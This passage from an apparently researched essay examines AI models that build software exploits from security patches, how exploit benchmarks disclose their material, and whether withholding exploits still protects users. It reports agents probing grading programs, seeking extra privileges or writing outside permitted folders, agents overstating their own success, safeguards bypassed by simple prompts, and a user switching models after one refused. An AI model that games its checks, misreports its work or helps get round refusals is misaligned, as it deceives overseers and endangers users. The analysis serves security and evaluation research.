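The summary does link to Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 159, which narrows the search. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 flaws as high severity and none as critical, and describes three of the high-severity flaws as ways around the sandbox. A skilled attacker would probably have looked at those three anyway, so the link revealed little.

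### Was two days enough?

The main argument for publishing so soon is that attackers could already do the same thing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had warned about GLM 5.3's hacking ability and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen safeguards. Once the weights were released, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model, and nobody could withdraw it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was the best open-weight model at hacking, roughly level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

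Z.ai's safeguards do not seem to have been much of an obstacle. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch's experience was similar. Epoch's researchers presented the task as a security exercise and otherwise behaved like real attackers, and no provider stopped them.

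The unpublished flaw strengthens this argument. If GLM 5.3 found it in every attempt, a criminal who gave the model a similar task would probably have found it too. Keeping the flaw secret before the fix protected users only as long as nobody else tried this.

Attackers could have done this, but Epoch's summary reports no real attacks of this kind on Firefox. By publishing, Epoch told criminals which model to use, roughly how much to spend and that Firefox was a more promising target than Chrome. Some of them were probably working on the idea already. In November, Google reported finding an AI tool designed to analyse patches and generate exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). But a criminal who had not yet tried it could learn from Epoch that $1,000 might be enough.

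A two-day wait seems defensible for what Epoch's summary contains. Users who had updated already had the fix, and other software developers needed an early warning because their own unshipped fixes might be exposed in the same way. Two days would have been much too short a wait for publishing the exploits themselves, which would have saved every attacker the money, the preparation and up to 48 hours of computing while many people were probably still using the affected versions.

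Waiting another two or three weeks would have done Epoch little harm and given more people time to update. Epoch would have had a stronger reason to move quickly if it had seen attacks under way, or if Mozilla had been slow to respond.

### Weekly updates

Firefox and Chrome had both moved to weekly updates by the time Epoch published. Sood (2026), in *Firefox is doubling its update pace*, reported that Mozilla announced its faster schedule in July 2026, when new versions still came out about once a month. Sylvestre Ledru, a director at Mozilla, called the change an "experiment" for the time being, according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule*. The new schedule took effect in September. The six versions Epoch tested cover 40 days, or a little under a week each.

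Suppose an attacker starts building an exploit on the day a version comes out, the next release fixes the flaw, and everyone installs that release immediately. The attacker can then use the exploit for the time between the two releases minus the time it took to build.

| Time between releases | Exploit built in 12 hours | Exploit built in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 27.5 days | 26 days |
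| 14 days | 13.5 days | 12 days |
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 5 days |
| 2 days | 1.5 days | None |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts the attacker's time by about four-fifths, but even the slower attacker has five days. In practice the period is often longer, because some fixes are still in testing at the next release and some users postpone the update. Weekly releases also don't protect users against flaws that Mozilla doesn't know about.

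Releasing updates every two days would be difficult. Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley says browsers need several days of testing before release (Antipov, 2026, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*). A hasty update that breaks the browser could also lead people to delay installing the next one.

### What Epoch recommends and what Mozilla plans

Ament and colleagues want developers to assume that attackers will use any published fix against the current release. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship and moving it from test versions to ordinary users faster. They also advise against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

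Some people seem to watch public code that closely. KIberblick describes a case from August in which someone scanned a security fix for the programming language OCaml ten minutes after a maintainer proposed it.

Mozilla had reached similar conclusions about the patch gap. In the post that Antipov summarises, Holley says Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3 can use some of Mozilla's fixes to exploit bugs that stronger models had found. Mozilla has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to search Firefox since February, and has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Each fix makes Firefox safer once users have it, but until then it may help a weaker model find a flaw it could not have found alone.

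Mozilla has gone back to keeping its regression tests private until a fix ships, and it checks new code for mistakes. Its main new idea is to stagger fixes to different layers of the browser. If fixes for the sandbox and fixes for the code that runs inside it are never awaiting release at the same time, published patches can supply only half of an attack. Mozilla has not set a date for this and doesn't want it to delay fixes.

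Epoch's experiment gives a reason to doubt that staggering would be enough. In the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 took one flaw from a published fix and found the other by itself, which is what staggering would force an attacker to do. Staggering would work better if Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws that such a model can find, but Mozilla had either missed this one or not yet fixed it.

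Keeping source code private protects software less than it once did, since Anthropic's model built exploits from compiled Windows patches. Epoch has not tested whether an open-weight model can do the same, and its researchers make no claim about whether such models will help attackers more than defenders overall. According to KIberblick, they are especially worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, because their updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

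## What benchmark authors publish and what they hold back

Anthropic published no exploits or transcripts from its Firefox and Windows tests, and Epoch's summary of its own test contains none either. Academic researchers have more reason to share such material, because some conferences expect it and other groups would rather reuse a benchmark than do all the work of building one. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in what they disclosed. One team published the exploit and transcript for every flaw it had reproduced, while another did not name the software behind its main results.

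### Releasing everything

The most open of the seven teams, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), built CVE-Genie, a program that automatically recreates known vulnerabilities, to give researchers realistic material for testing security tools. Recreating vulnerabilities by hand is slow. Their paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, cites an earlier project that spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws in Linux.

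CVE-Genie uses several agents to reproduce a vulnerability. The first collects and summarises the CVE entry, the advisory, the patch and any existing PoC. Others rebuild the vulnerable version of the software and get it running. Another writes an exploit, and the last writes a program that checks whether the exploit worked. Critic agents review these steps and send faulty work back. Using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. No PoC was available for 231 of the 428, so CVE-Genie may have written the first public exploit for many of them.

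The team released the program and instructions for running it, along with the agents' conversations, intermediate files, final exploit and checking program for each reproduced flaw. A second archive holds the runs from the team's other experiments and from the full set of 841 CVEs.

Ullah and colleagues used only flaws with a public patch, and argue that this prevents attackers from using the material against real systems. Their claim is too strong, because a patch protects only the people who install it. The newest flaws dated from May 2025. If the material went online with the paper before the end of that year, those flaws had been public for eight months at most. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems were patched every 107 days, in line with Moody's median, at least a fifth of affected systems would still have been vulnerable.

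The program itself may be a longer-lasting risk, since anyone can run it on future CVEs. Ullah and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that defenders will gain more than attackers. They also hope that other researchers will use the logs to train open models, which had done poorly at the task. Better open models would help groups with small budgets, but also attackers, who could then do the same work without a commercial provider that might block them.

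Publishing this much lets outsiders check the results, which they have some reason to do because language models wrote the programs that decided whether each exploit had worked. In a smaller trial, CVE-Genie produced an accurate checking program for 15 of 16 correct exploits. The team examined 50 of the successful reproductions by hand. Outsiders can check any of the other 378 by opening its folder and running the exploit.

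Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, took a similar view of publication but used older flaws. They gave GPT-4o and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 public information about 100 web vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2024. Given only a short description, each model produced a working proof of concept for eight of them. When the models also had the patch and the affected source files, GPT-4o succeeded on 21 and DeepSeek-R1 on 34. More code and better prompts raised these figures to 68 and 72.

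The team has promised to publish its prompts, results and the whole benchmark, including a working PoC for each flaw, once the paper is accepted. Some of the models' PoCs are already public. The US National Vulnerability Database accepted 14, and Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, accepted nine. Rohlf found public exploits for the GPT-4 study's flaws through links in the same US database, so an agent with web search could probably find these 14 PoCs too. Later tests that use those flaws will have to keep the agent offline.

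In their ethics statement, Zhao and colleagues describe the PoCs as harmless tools for confirming a flaw and stress that they ran them only on local copies. They don't discuss people who still run the old versions, though probably fewer people are exposed to these flaws than to ones disclosed last month. Using old flaws made publication safer, but it also made the scores less trustworthy, because the models may have seen solutions to many of them in training.

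### Known flaws, partial release

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench, their test on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, in May 2026. All the flaws had patches, and none had been reported before 2024. The code and packaged test environments are online. Each environment specifies the exact version of every component, including the operating system, so a researcher who rebuilds it in a few years should get the same test.

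The transcripts are online too, but only those from publicly available models. This restriction excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which ran code of its choice through 18 of the flaws. The public models did so through only one, so the restriction kept nearly all the complete exploits private. Lee and Brumley don't explain it, and their appendix on open science, where an explanation would belong, still contains the conference's instructions to authors. The same restriction would protect much less in a repeat of the test today, because public models have improved so much that their transcripts would probably contain many working exploits.

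Readers therefore can't check some of the paper's most striking claims. One is that Mythos Preview carried out an attack by a route that Lee and another expert had considered and rejected as too complex. The evidence is in a transcript that outsiders can't read.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 898 tasks built from flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. OpenAI was running this benchmark when its agents broke into Hugging Face. In each task, the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret string. With the usual defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the assigned flaw in 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 120.

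Every flaw in the benchmark had a patch before it was added. If the tests reveal unknown vulnerabilities or new techniques, Wang and colleagues say they will withhold the related material until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. Their ethics statement has no such rule for the working exploits against known flaws. The paper describes one attack on V8 step by step, but it fails when the usual defences are on.

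The rule for new findings could matter often, because the agents frequently switched away from their assigned flaw. Across all seven models, 575 runs retrieved the secret, 206 of them by some other route. Some agents had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, while others had decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Many of the flaws they found may be old ones that the maintainers have since fixed, but a tester can't know that without checking each one against the current version.

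*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses much newer flaws to evaluate a system that writes and tests exploits for web applications. The 25 vulnerabilities were disclosed between February 2025 and September 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. Given the basic facts from each advisory, the system produced working exploits for 10 of the 25, including four of the 11 that had no public exploit.

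The team sent the maintainers every exploit it had generated for an advisory that lacked one. This goes beyond what the usual disclosure rules require.

Yet the paper also prints a complete exploit for an application whose advisory gave neither an exploit nor steps to reproduce the flaw. The flaw became public in August 2026, at most about four months before the paper appeared. By the same constant-rate estimate, at least 44% of affected systems would still have been vulnerable. The attack needs a valid login, which limits the danger, but a description of the result would have served most readers just as well. Oke and colleagues say they will release their code, data and results "soon". If the results include the exploits, exploits for other recent flaws will become public too.

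### Flaws that nobody has fixed

The two most cautious teams were working with vulnerabilities that had no patch.

*MobileCybench* tests whether agents can find flaws in 13 Android apps. After each attack, it runs probes to check that certain rules still hold, such as that one user can't read another's files. A probe can therefore detect a flaw its author didn't know about. While building and running the benchmark, the researchers found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. By the time of the paper, maintainers had confirmed 12 of them and patched seven.

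The researchers released the software that runs the test, the 13 app environments and all 495 probes. They also released "reference vulnerabilities" for five flaws that were already public. Each pairs a vulnerable version of an app with a repaired one, so testers can tell whether an exploit used that flaw. The researchers are withholding the other reference vulnerabilities until fixes ship. They are also withholding the agents' exploits and run logs, because these would give an attacker a working exploit against the tested versions.

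This choice is sensible because other researchers can test their own agents, and a probe describes what an app must guarantee without showing how to break it. But it gives only limited protection, since the paper lists how many vulnerabilities the agents found in each app, and an attacker can also run an agent in the released environments. With two attempts of two hours each and no source code, the best agent broke at least one guarantee in seven of the 13 apps when it could install a malicious app on the same phone. All five agents found the same four flaws, so an attacker with a similar agent would hardly need the logs to find them.

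In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) withheld much more. They compared how well agents attack and repair software in five private test environments. Four contain flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth is a variant they constructed. Agents scored better at repair in two environments and better at attack in the other three.

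The team does not name the software and keeps the code, the exploit instructions, the patches and the transcripts private. It also withholds the detailed scoring rules and even the general type of each flaw, from which an attacker could learn what to look for. It has released anonymised results and the scripts that calculate the paper's tables from them.

Heldt and colleagues give two reasons for holding material back. Publishing before the maintainers finish their repairs would endanger users, and published solutions could end up in the training data of later models. The first reason is hard to fault, since users can't install a fix that doesn't exist. As for the second, unpublished solutions are the main attraction of such a test, because an agent can't look them up. The researchers add that a solution missing from the public record may still be in the training data.

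| Study | Age of flaws | Items released | Items withheld | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues, CVE-Genie | June 2024 to May 2025 | Program, transcripts, exploits, checking programs | Nothing | Not needed, as every flaw has a public patch |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2017 to 2024 | 23 PoCs | Prompts, benchmark and results, until acceptance | None given |
| Lee and Brumley, ExploitBench | 2024 or later, all patched | Code, environments, public models' transcripts | Mythos Preview's transcripts | None given |
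| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | Various, all patched | Scores, account of one attack | New findings, until a patch or 90 days | Responsible disclosure |
| Oke and colleagues, Ulysses | February 2025 to September 2026 | One recent exploit in full | Code, data and results, until "soon" | None given |
| *MobileCybench* | Mostly new, some unpatched | Environments, 495 probes, five reference vulnerabilities | Exploits, run logs, other reference vulnerabilities | They would give attackers a working exploit |
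| Heldt and colleagues | Some unpatched | Anonymised results, analysis scripts | Targets, exploit instructions, patches, transcripts | Unfinished disclosure and contamination |

How much each team released only loosely matched the danger. The two teams working with unpatched flaws were the most careful. But Oke and colleagues printed an exploit for a flaw that was a few months old, while Lee and Brumley withheld transcripts about flaws whose fixes had reached Chrome users long before. Three of the seven teams gave no reason for what they withheld.

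### What outsiders can't check

ExploitGym shows how far a score can mislead someone who can't read the transcripts. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210. Language models then read the transcripts and exploits to judge whether the agent had used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5's runs had two such judges, and human reviewers settled their disagreements. The judging lowered the counts to 157 for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, so counting secrets alone would have overstated them by 44% and 75%, respectively.

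Even the corrected figures depend on a judgement that others might want to check. Only one judge, Claude Code, assessed Mythos Preview's runs, and it is made by the same company as the model. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 runs, Claude Code twice accepted an exploit for the wrong flaw, while the other judge made no mistakes. The count of 157 is probably about right, but an outsider would need the transcripts to confirm it.

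Transcripts also show when an agent has looked up the answer. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find known flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. In early trials, some agents found published reports of the flaws on the web, so the researchers told the agents to stay offline. Readers who see only the final scores can't tell whether the agents obeyed. Similarly, the *MobileCybench* audit found four look-ups, and readers have to trust the researchers' count.

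Grading errors are harder to find when the scoring rules are secret. Heldt and colleagues discarded two results from one experiment because of faulty tests. They also ran 41 checks on a deliberately broken version of one program, and seven of the security checks passed it, though a separate check rejected it. A security check alone may mistake a broken program for a repaired one, because a program that does nothing can be impossible to attack. *MobileCybench* edited several probes after crediting an agent with a success, though no edit made a probe accept more than before.

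In each of these cases, the researchers found the problem themselves and reported it. Outsiders might find other problems. Public grading programs helped expose the loophole in CVE-Bench.

An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for outside checking. Oke and colleagues let agents judge their own attacks on a set of artificial test cases. Only 42% of the successes reported by agents in the full system were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. In a sample of repairs from the private environments, Heldt and colleagues found 12 with known scores in which the agent had claimed complete success. Nine of these had received less than full marks.

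### Why rerunning the test isn't enough

A team that publishes its test environment but keeps the transcripts private might argue that doubters can rerun the test. Rerunning it works for finding errors in the grading program, but less well for checking a particular published score.

Rerunning a benchmark can be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per ExploitGym task, so running all 898 tasks once would cost around $31,000. Reading the existing transcripts would be far cheaper, even after paying for a language model to help.

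A second run may also give a different result without either run being wrong. When Neef and colleagues ran every test three times, the most consistent model gave the same outcome all three times in 95% of cases, but two others did so in only 50%. If an outsider's agent fails where the original succeeded, the outsider can't tell whether the original agent cheated or the new one failed by chance.

The model may refuse as well. Wang and colleagues tested models through programmes that let approved researchers work without the usual safeguards. When they turned OpenAI's safeguards back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88% of cases the safeguards stopped the agent before it used any tools. Even though the *MobileCybench* team had Anthropic's approval for security work, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 refused in 42% of its runs.

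Once a company changes or withdraws the model behind an agent, the original transcripts may be the only way to find out how the agent got its score.

### Access for vetted researchers

Heldt and colleagues invite other researchers to request controlled access to their environments. They promise to help with a full reproduction, as far as the unfinished disclosures allow. While the paper is under anonymous review, requests can go through the reviewers. The group behind the GPT-4 study offered its prompt on request, and it offers most of its CVE-Bench exploits the same way.

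This lets a few people check the work without giving the exploits to everyone. However, the researchers decide who may see it, and they have little incentive to choose a harsh critic. Neither Heldt and colleagues nor the GPT-4 study specifies who would qualify for access.

A third party could make the decision instead. AI companies already vet security researchers before switching off a model's safeguards, as they did for ExploitGym, and benchmark authors could accept that approval as a starting point. A conference could also appoint a reviewer to rerun a sample of the exploits and report how many worked. The reviewer would need access for only a few days, and the exploits could stay on the benchmark authors' machines.

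Researchers who keep material private can still show later that they haven't altered it. Heldt and colleagues published a list of hashes, short fingerprints calculated from files. If a team publishes the hash of a withheld transcript, anyone who later receives the transcript can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches. A match shows that the transcript hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

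### Redacted transcripts and published audits

None of the seven teams' release statements includes redacted transcripts. The closest example is a timeline in the ExploitBench paper, which shows roughly when Mythos Preview reached each stage of the attack during one run. The run took 94 turns and cost about $43. The timeline contains no code, so it is of little use to attackers or to readers who want to check the result.

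A more useful version could omit the code and the agent's reasoning but keep the time of each action, the tool the agent used, any web addresses it opened and the result of each grading attempt. Such a record would have shown whether the agent in the GPT-4 study had opened pages containing exploits, which was Rohlf's main question about the study. It would not show which flaw an exploit used. The judges in ExploitGym needed the exploit itself to determine that.

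Redaction is also a lot of work. Mythos Preview's successful ExploitGym runs averaged about 226 calls to the model, so its 157 successes contain roughly 35,000 responses. Editing them all by hand would be tedious, and an automatic filter might miss a code fragment that reveals the attack. Keeping only a fixed list of harmless fields would be safer than trying to delete every dangerous passage.

Audits are easier to publish. Lee and Brumley searched the records of 615 runs for signs of cheating. They found 429 PoCs that relied on a fixed memory address, which can't work reliably because the grading program changes the memory layout between rounds. In 19 cases, the agent tried to inspect the grading program or gain extra privileges on the test machine, and in two more it tried to write files outside its permitted folder. None of these attempts earned credit. Readers can repeat the search on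 the released transcripts for the public models, but they have to trust it for the rest.

### Delayed release

MobileCybench and ExploitGym both plan to release some withheld material later, and CVE-Bench came out at least nine months after the vulnerabilities it tests became public. Zhao and colleagues and Oke and colleagues have also postponed their releases, promising them on journal acceptance or "soon", but neither timing depends on how many people have patched.

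*MobileCybench* sets a better condition by releasing each reference vulnerability only after a fix ships, but users are still exposed until they install the fix. Phones can install app updates automatically, so waiting a few weeks may be enough for a flaw in the app itself. Several of these apps also connect to a server that the user runs at home or at work. The user may take much longer to update that server, so a flaw in it would justify a longer wait.

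ExploitGym's 90-day limit follows the usual rule for newly discovered flaws. But a short public description could put the same pressure on a slow maintainer, and the exploit could stay private until users have had time to install a patch.

Publishing late reduces the value of transcripts less than that of the test itself, which goes out of date as new models appear. A transcript from 2026 will be just as useful in 2028 for checking a 2026 score, and by then far fewer systems will have the flaw. A team could therefore publish its environments early and its transcripts a year or two later.

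Some transcripts would still be risky after such a delay because they show methods that work on other flaws. CVE-Genie's logs are an example, since the team hopes others will use them to train models. Wang and colleagues recognise this danger in their rule for new findings, which covers techniques as well as vulnerabilities. But it ends when a patch is available or after 90 days, and a technique may still work on other flaws after one is patched.

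## Whether withholding still protects anyone once a patch is public

A tester who keeps an exploit private assumes that attackers won't soon have their own. That assumption is harder to defend once a patch is public, because attackers can then start from the same material as the tester's agent. Three events in 2026 suggest that some attackers already do, although people drew conclusions from each that went beyond what anyone had observed.

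### Probes ten minutes after a fix

In August 2026, developers posted a fix for a flaw in a web library for the programming language OCaml so that others could discuss it. Willison recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that about ten minutes later, requests probing for that kind of flaw were reaching the website of Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code for security fixes.

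According to the timeline in CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the project received the report on 11 August, published the fix on the 14th and released a repaired version on the 20th. Anyone watching the code could therefore see the fix six days before ordinary users could install the new version. Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable by normal standards.

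Willison inferred the cause of the probes he observed. Automated scanners try common attacks on public websites all the time, so a few matching requests could have arrived by coincidence. Counting similar requests from the days before the fix would help settle whether they did. He doesn't mention any successful attack.

Madhavapeddy also found that his own agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which did it.

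This was a direct test, but it covered one flaw, and Madhavapeddy already knew the answer. Someone following a vague rumour would also have to recognise and discard false leads. Still, the result makes Heldt and colleagues look less overcautious for hiding even the general type of each unpatched flaw in their study. The GPT-4 study published CVE numbers, which lead to much fuller descriptions than a rumour provides.

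Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. He said on Hacker News, a technology forum, that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the past month. GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers to rclone's flaws, used to take two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he has to release fixes before the numbers arrive. Defenders who rely on the CVE catalogue may therefore learn of a flaw weeks after someone who watches the code.

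### A Linux fix that an outsider recognised

The second event involved Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The day it became public, Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were insufficient and shared a further patch. He published the code without an explanation, but told a closed list of Linux security engineers why the patch mattered. The engineers had agreed to stay silent for a few days.

The embargo did not last that long. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes how someone outside the group noticed the change, understood its importance and said so publicly. The engineers then treated the embargo as over and released the details.

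The outsider's post is documented, but any role AI played in it is not. The essay's author argues that AI makes such discoveries more likely, but doesn't claim that the outsider used it. To test the idea, the author gave the patch to three leading models, and all three identified it as a security fix. Given only the changed lines of code, Gemini classified it as definitely a security fix, GPT as probably one and Claude as probably not one.

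The author ran each model once and showed them no ordinary fixes for comparison, so the test did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to someone searching a busy project. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes fix serious flaws, and a model recognises 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 67 changes, of which only 18 would be worth attacking. If it flagged half of the harmless changes, the attacker would have 508 to examine. A more capable model could do much of this sorting, but the attacker would still have to pay for it.

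The embargo was also under threat because a second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported the flaw nine hours after Kim did. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is only about 1.4%. Copy Fail had probably drawn many researchers to the same part of the kernel, so Chen's report doesn't prove that rediscovery is now this fast everywhere. But *SoK* describes a similar case from October, when three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

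Embargoes also failed before AI. *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026) points to a long history of embargo breaches and to companies that publish their fixes before others are ready. It adds that researchers and criminals have long studied patches to find flaws that a vendor fixed quietly. AI has reduced the work this takes, but some of the secrecy was already weak.

### A tool on an attacker's server

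On 16 November, Google reported that attackers had built a program that automatically turned security patches into exploits. Google's analysts found the program, exploit_agent, on a server its operators had left exposed. The program monitored widely used web applications. When a security update appeared, it compared the old code with the new, wrote an exploit and launched it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*. No human had to take part, as Riley also reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026).

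This event is better evidence of attackers' intentions than the other two, because the operators built the tool for attacks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it was used outside the laboratory. *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response* (Application Security Standards) also describes a working tool, though one that automates familiar techniques instead of inventing new ones. The tool connects to several language models, which may let its operators switch models when one refuses, as Madhavapeddy did.

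Finding a tool does not establish how well it works or how much of the world's hacking such tools now account for. A tool that fails on nearly every patch could still be useful to criminals, who only need it to succeed somewhere. Lbath and colleagues, whose evidence ends nine days before Google's announcement, found confirmed attacks involving AI agents but no source that attributed a measurable share of break-ins to them.

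### The case against withholding

These events support an argument against withholding exploits once a patch is public. The patch shows where the flaw is, and attackers have models capable of turning that information into an exploit. Withholding an exploit therefore delays attackers by a few hours or days at most, while denying defenders something they could use to test their protections.

Attackers sometimes don't even need the patch to build an exploit. The newsletter BagheeraAltered, citing the security company Sysdig, describes a 2026 case involving a flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing Python programs. Hackers built an exploit from the developer's advisory, without needing a published one, and began using it ten hours after the flaw was disclosed.

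Cost is no longer much of an obstacle either. Windows exploits built with Claude Mythos Preview cost about $2,000 each in Anthropic's test, and Epoch's attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 per version. Companies also can't keep the necessary ability to themselves for long. In an Anthropic comparison on browser-engine flaws, cited by Lbath and colleagues, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners first got access to Mythos Preview.

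Linux maintainers have drawn a similar conclusion about secrecy before a fix. They now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, since others with the same model can probably find it too.

### What attackers could do and what they bother to do

Lucas Holt objected to this reasoning in a mailing-list discussion in April. He wrote that another person's model could find the same flaw, but that this doesn't mean anyone is looking for it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Holt (2026) expects people to scan large, popular projects widely and smaller ones less, and he asks for at least a few days' warning.

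He was writing about flaws without a fix, but the same gap between ability and effort exists for one-days. Google's example fits his view, since exploit_agent watched popular applications. The OCaml incident fits it less well, because if the probes were a response to the fix, someone was watching a fairly specialised library.

Reliability also still matters, since GLM 5.3 succeeded in only 12% of attempts. An attacker can try again, but this helps only with flaws that the model can sometimes exploit. An attacker also has to set up the vulnerable software and check the result, which a tester has already done.

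The Windows test is the clearest example of a public patch that did not enable everyone to build an exploit. Only Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, took full control of the machine. Publishing its eight exploits in June 2026 would have given attackers something that none of the public models tested could produce from the patches. That advantage may have shrunk by late August, when Z.ai released GLM 5.3's weights, although nobody has shown that GLM 5.3 can build exploits from compiled Windows patches.

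Most flaws are never attacked. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined whether vulnerabilities found with AI were more dangerous than others. Poireault reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) that VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. This roughly matches the rate for all vulnerabilities. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

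The figure covers flaws that AI helped to find, not ones it helped to exploit. It supports Holt's point, because these flaws were within reach of people with good models and attackers still ignored nearly all of them. But it probably understates how many will eventually be exploited, because many of the flaws were new, attackers sometimes take months to use one, and some attacks go undetected.

It also leaves out most of what AI has found. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, but only 126 had become published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. The *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) separately tracked 1,611 AI-discovered findings against a 90-day deadline, and developers had released patches for only 27 of them by 21 July. Attackers will be able to study each later patch once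 it is released.

Testers also don't choose flaws at random. All 40 flaws in CVE-Bench, for example, were critical and in web applications. According to Poireault, content management systems, which run many websites, accounted for a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers would probably want more than 1% of the flaws in a benchmark full of such flaws.

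### Whether attacks have become faster

If AI had made withholding pointless, we would expect attacks to follow disclosure more quickly than before. The available measures do not all agree.

| Source | Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to CISA listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days (2022 to 2025) | 2 to 5 days |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to first public exploit code | 1 to 2 days (2020 to 2025) | 5 days |
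| Poireault | Share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of the CVE record | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Poireault | Median time from CVE record to VulnCheck's exploited list | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

Only the last measure shows attacks speeding up. It includes flaws that attackers first used long after disclosure, which Lbath and colleagues exclude. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200 in the half-year, so the change seems to come from later attacks. Attackers may be getting to older one-days sooner, which would be a problem for a tester who relies on a 90-day wait. A change in the mix of flaws on the list could also explain the result.

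Slow CVE assignment could distort these figures, but it would make attacks look faster. If a CVE number arrives three weeks after the fix, an attack 22 days after the fix appears to come only one day after the CVE record. The delays that Craig-Wood described therefore probably don't explain why the early figures show no acceleration.

The timing of the data is a bigger weakness. VulnCheck's figures end in June, and the CISA figures cover records published up to mid-July, before Z.ai released GLM 5.3's weights in August. Most of the data also predates the OCaml probes and Google's report. Google's analysts counted more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving towards industrial-scale use of AI models.

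Lbath and colleagues suggest that the pace may be steady because defenders are absorbing more findings without falling behind, or because attackers don't yet use AI on a large scale, or don't use it in ways that the catalogues record. If attackers are slow to adopt AI, a tester who publishes a ready-made exploit saves them work they aren't yet doing for themselves, but one more exploit may change very little if they already have more than they can use.

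The number of disclosures makes the second possibility plausible. CVE records from January to October more than doubled, from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026, while early exploitation stayed about level. Attackers evidently did not expand their work in proportion to the supply of flaws. They may lack exploits, or they may lack the time and staff to find victims and profit from attacking them. If they lack time and staff, publishing an exploit could lead them to switch targets without increasing the total number of attacks, though users of the newly targeted product would still be worse off.

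### Does published exploit code lead to attacks?

A great deal of exploit code is in circulation. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. It also added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and about 420 of them (47.7%) had 2025 numbers.

Based on those two counts, attackers had used at most about 4% of the flaws with exploit code, assuming such code existed for all 420. Attackers exploited about 1% of all 2025 flaws, according to *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Flaws with exploit code were thus at most about four times as likely as the average flaw to be attacked.

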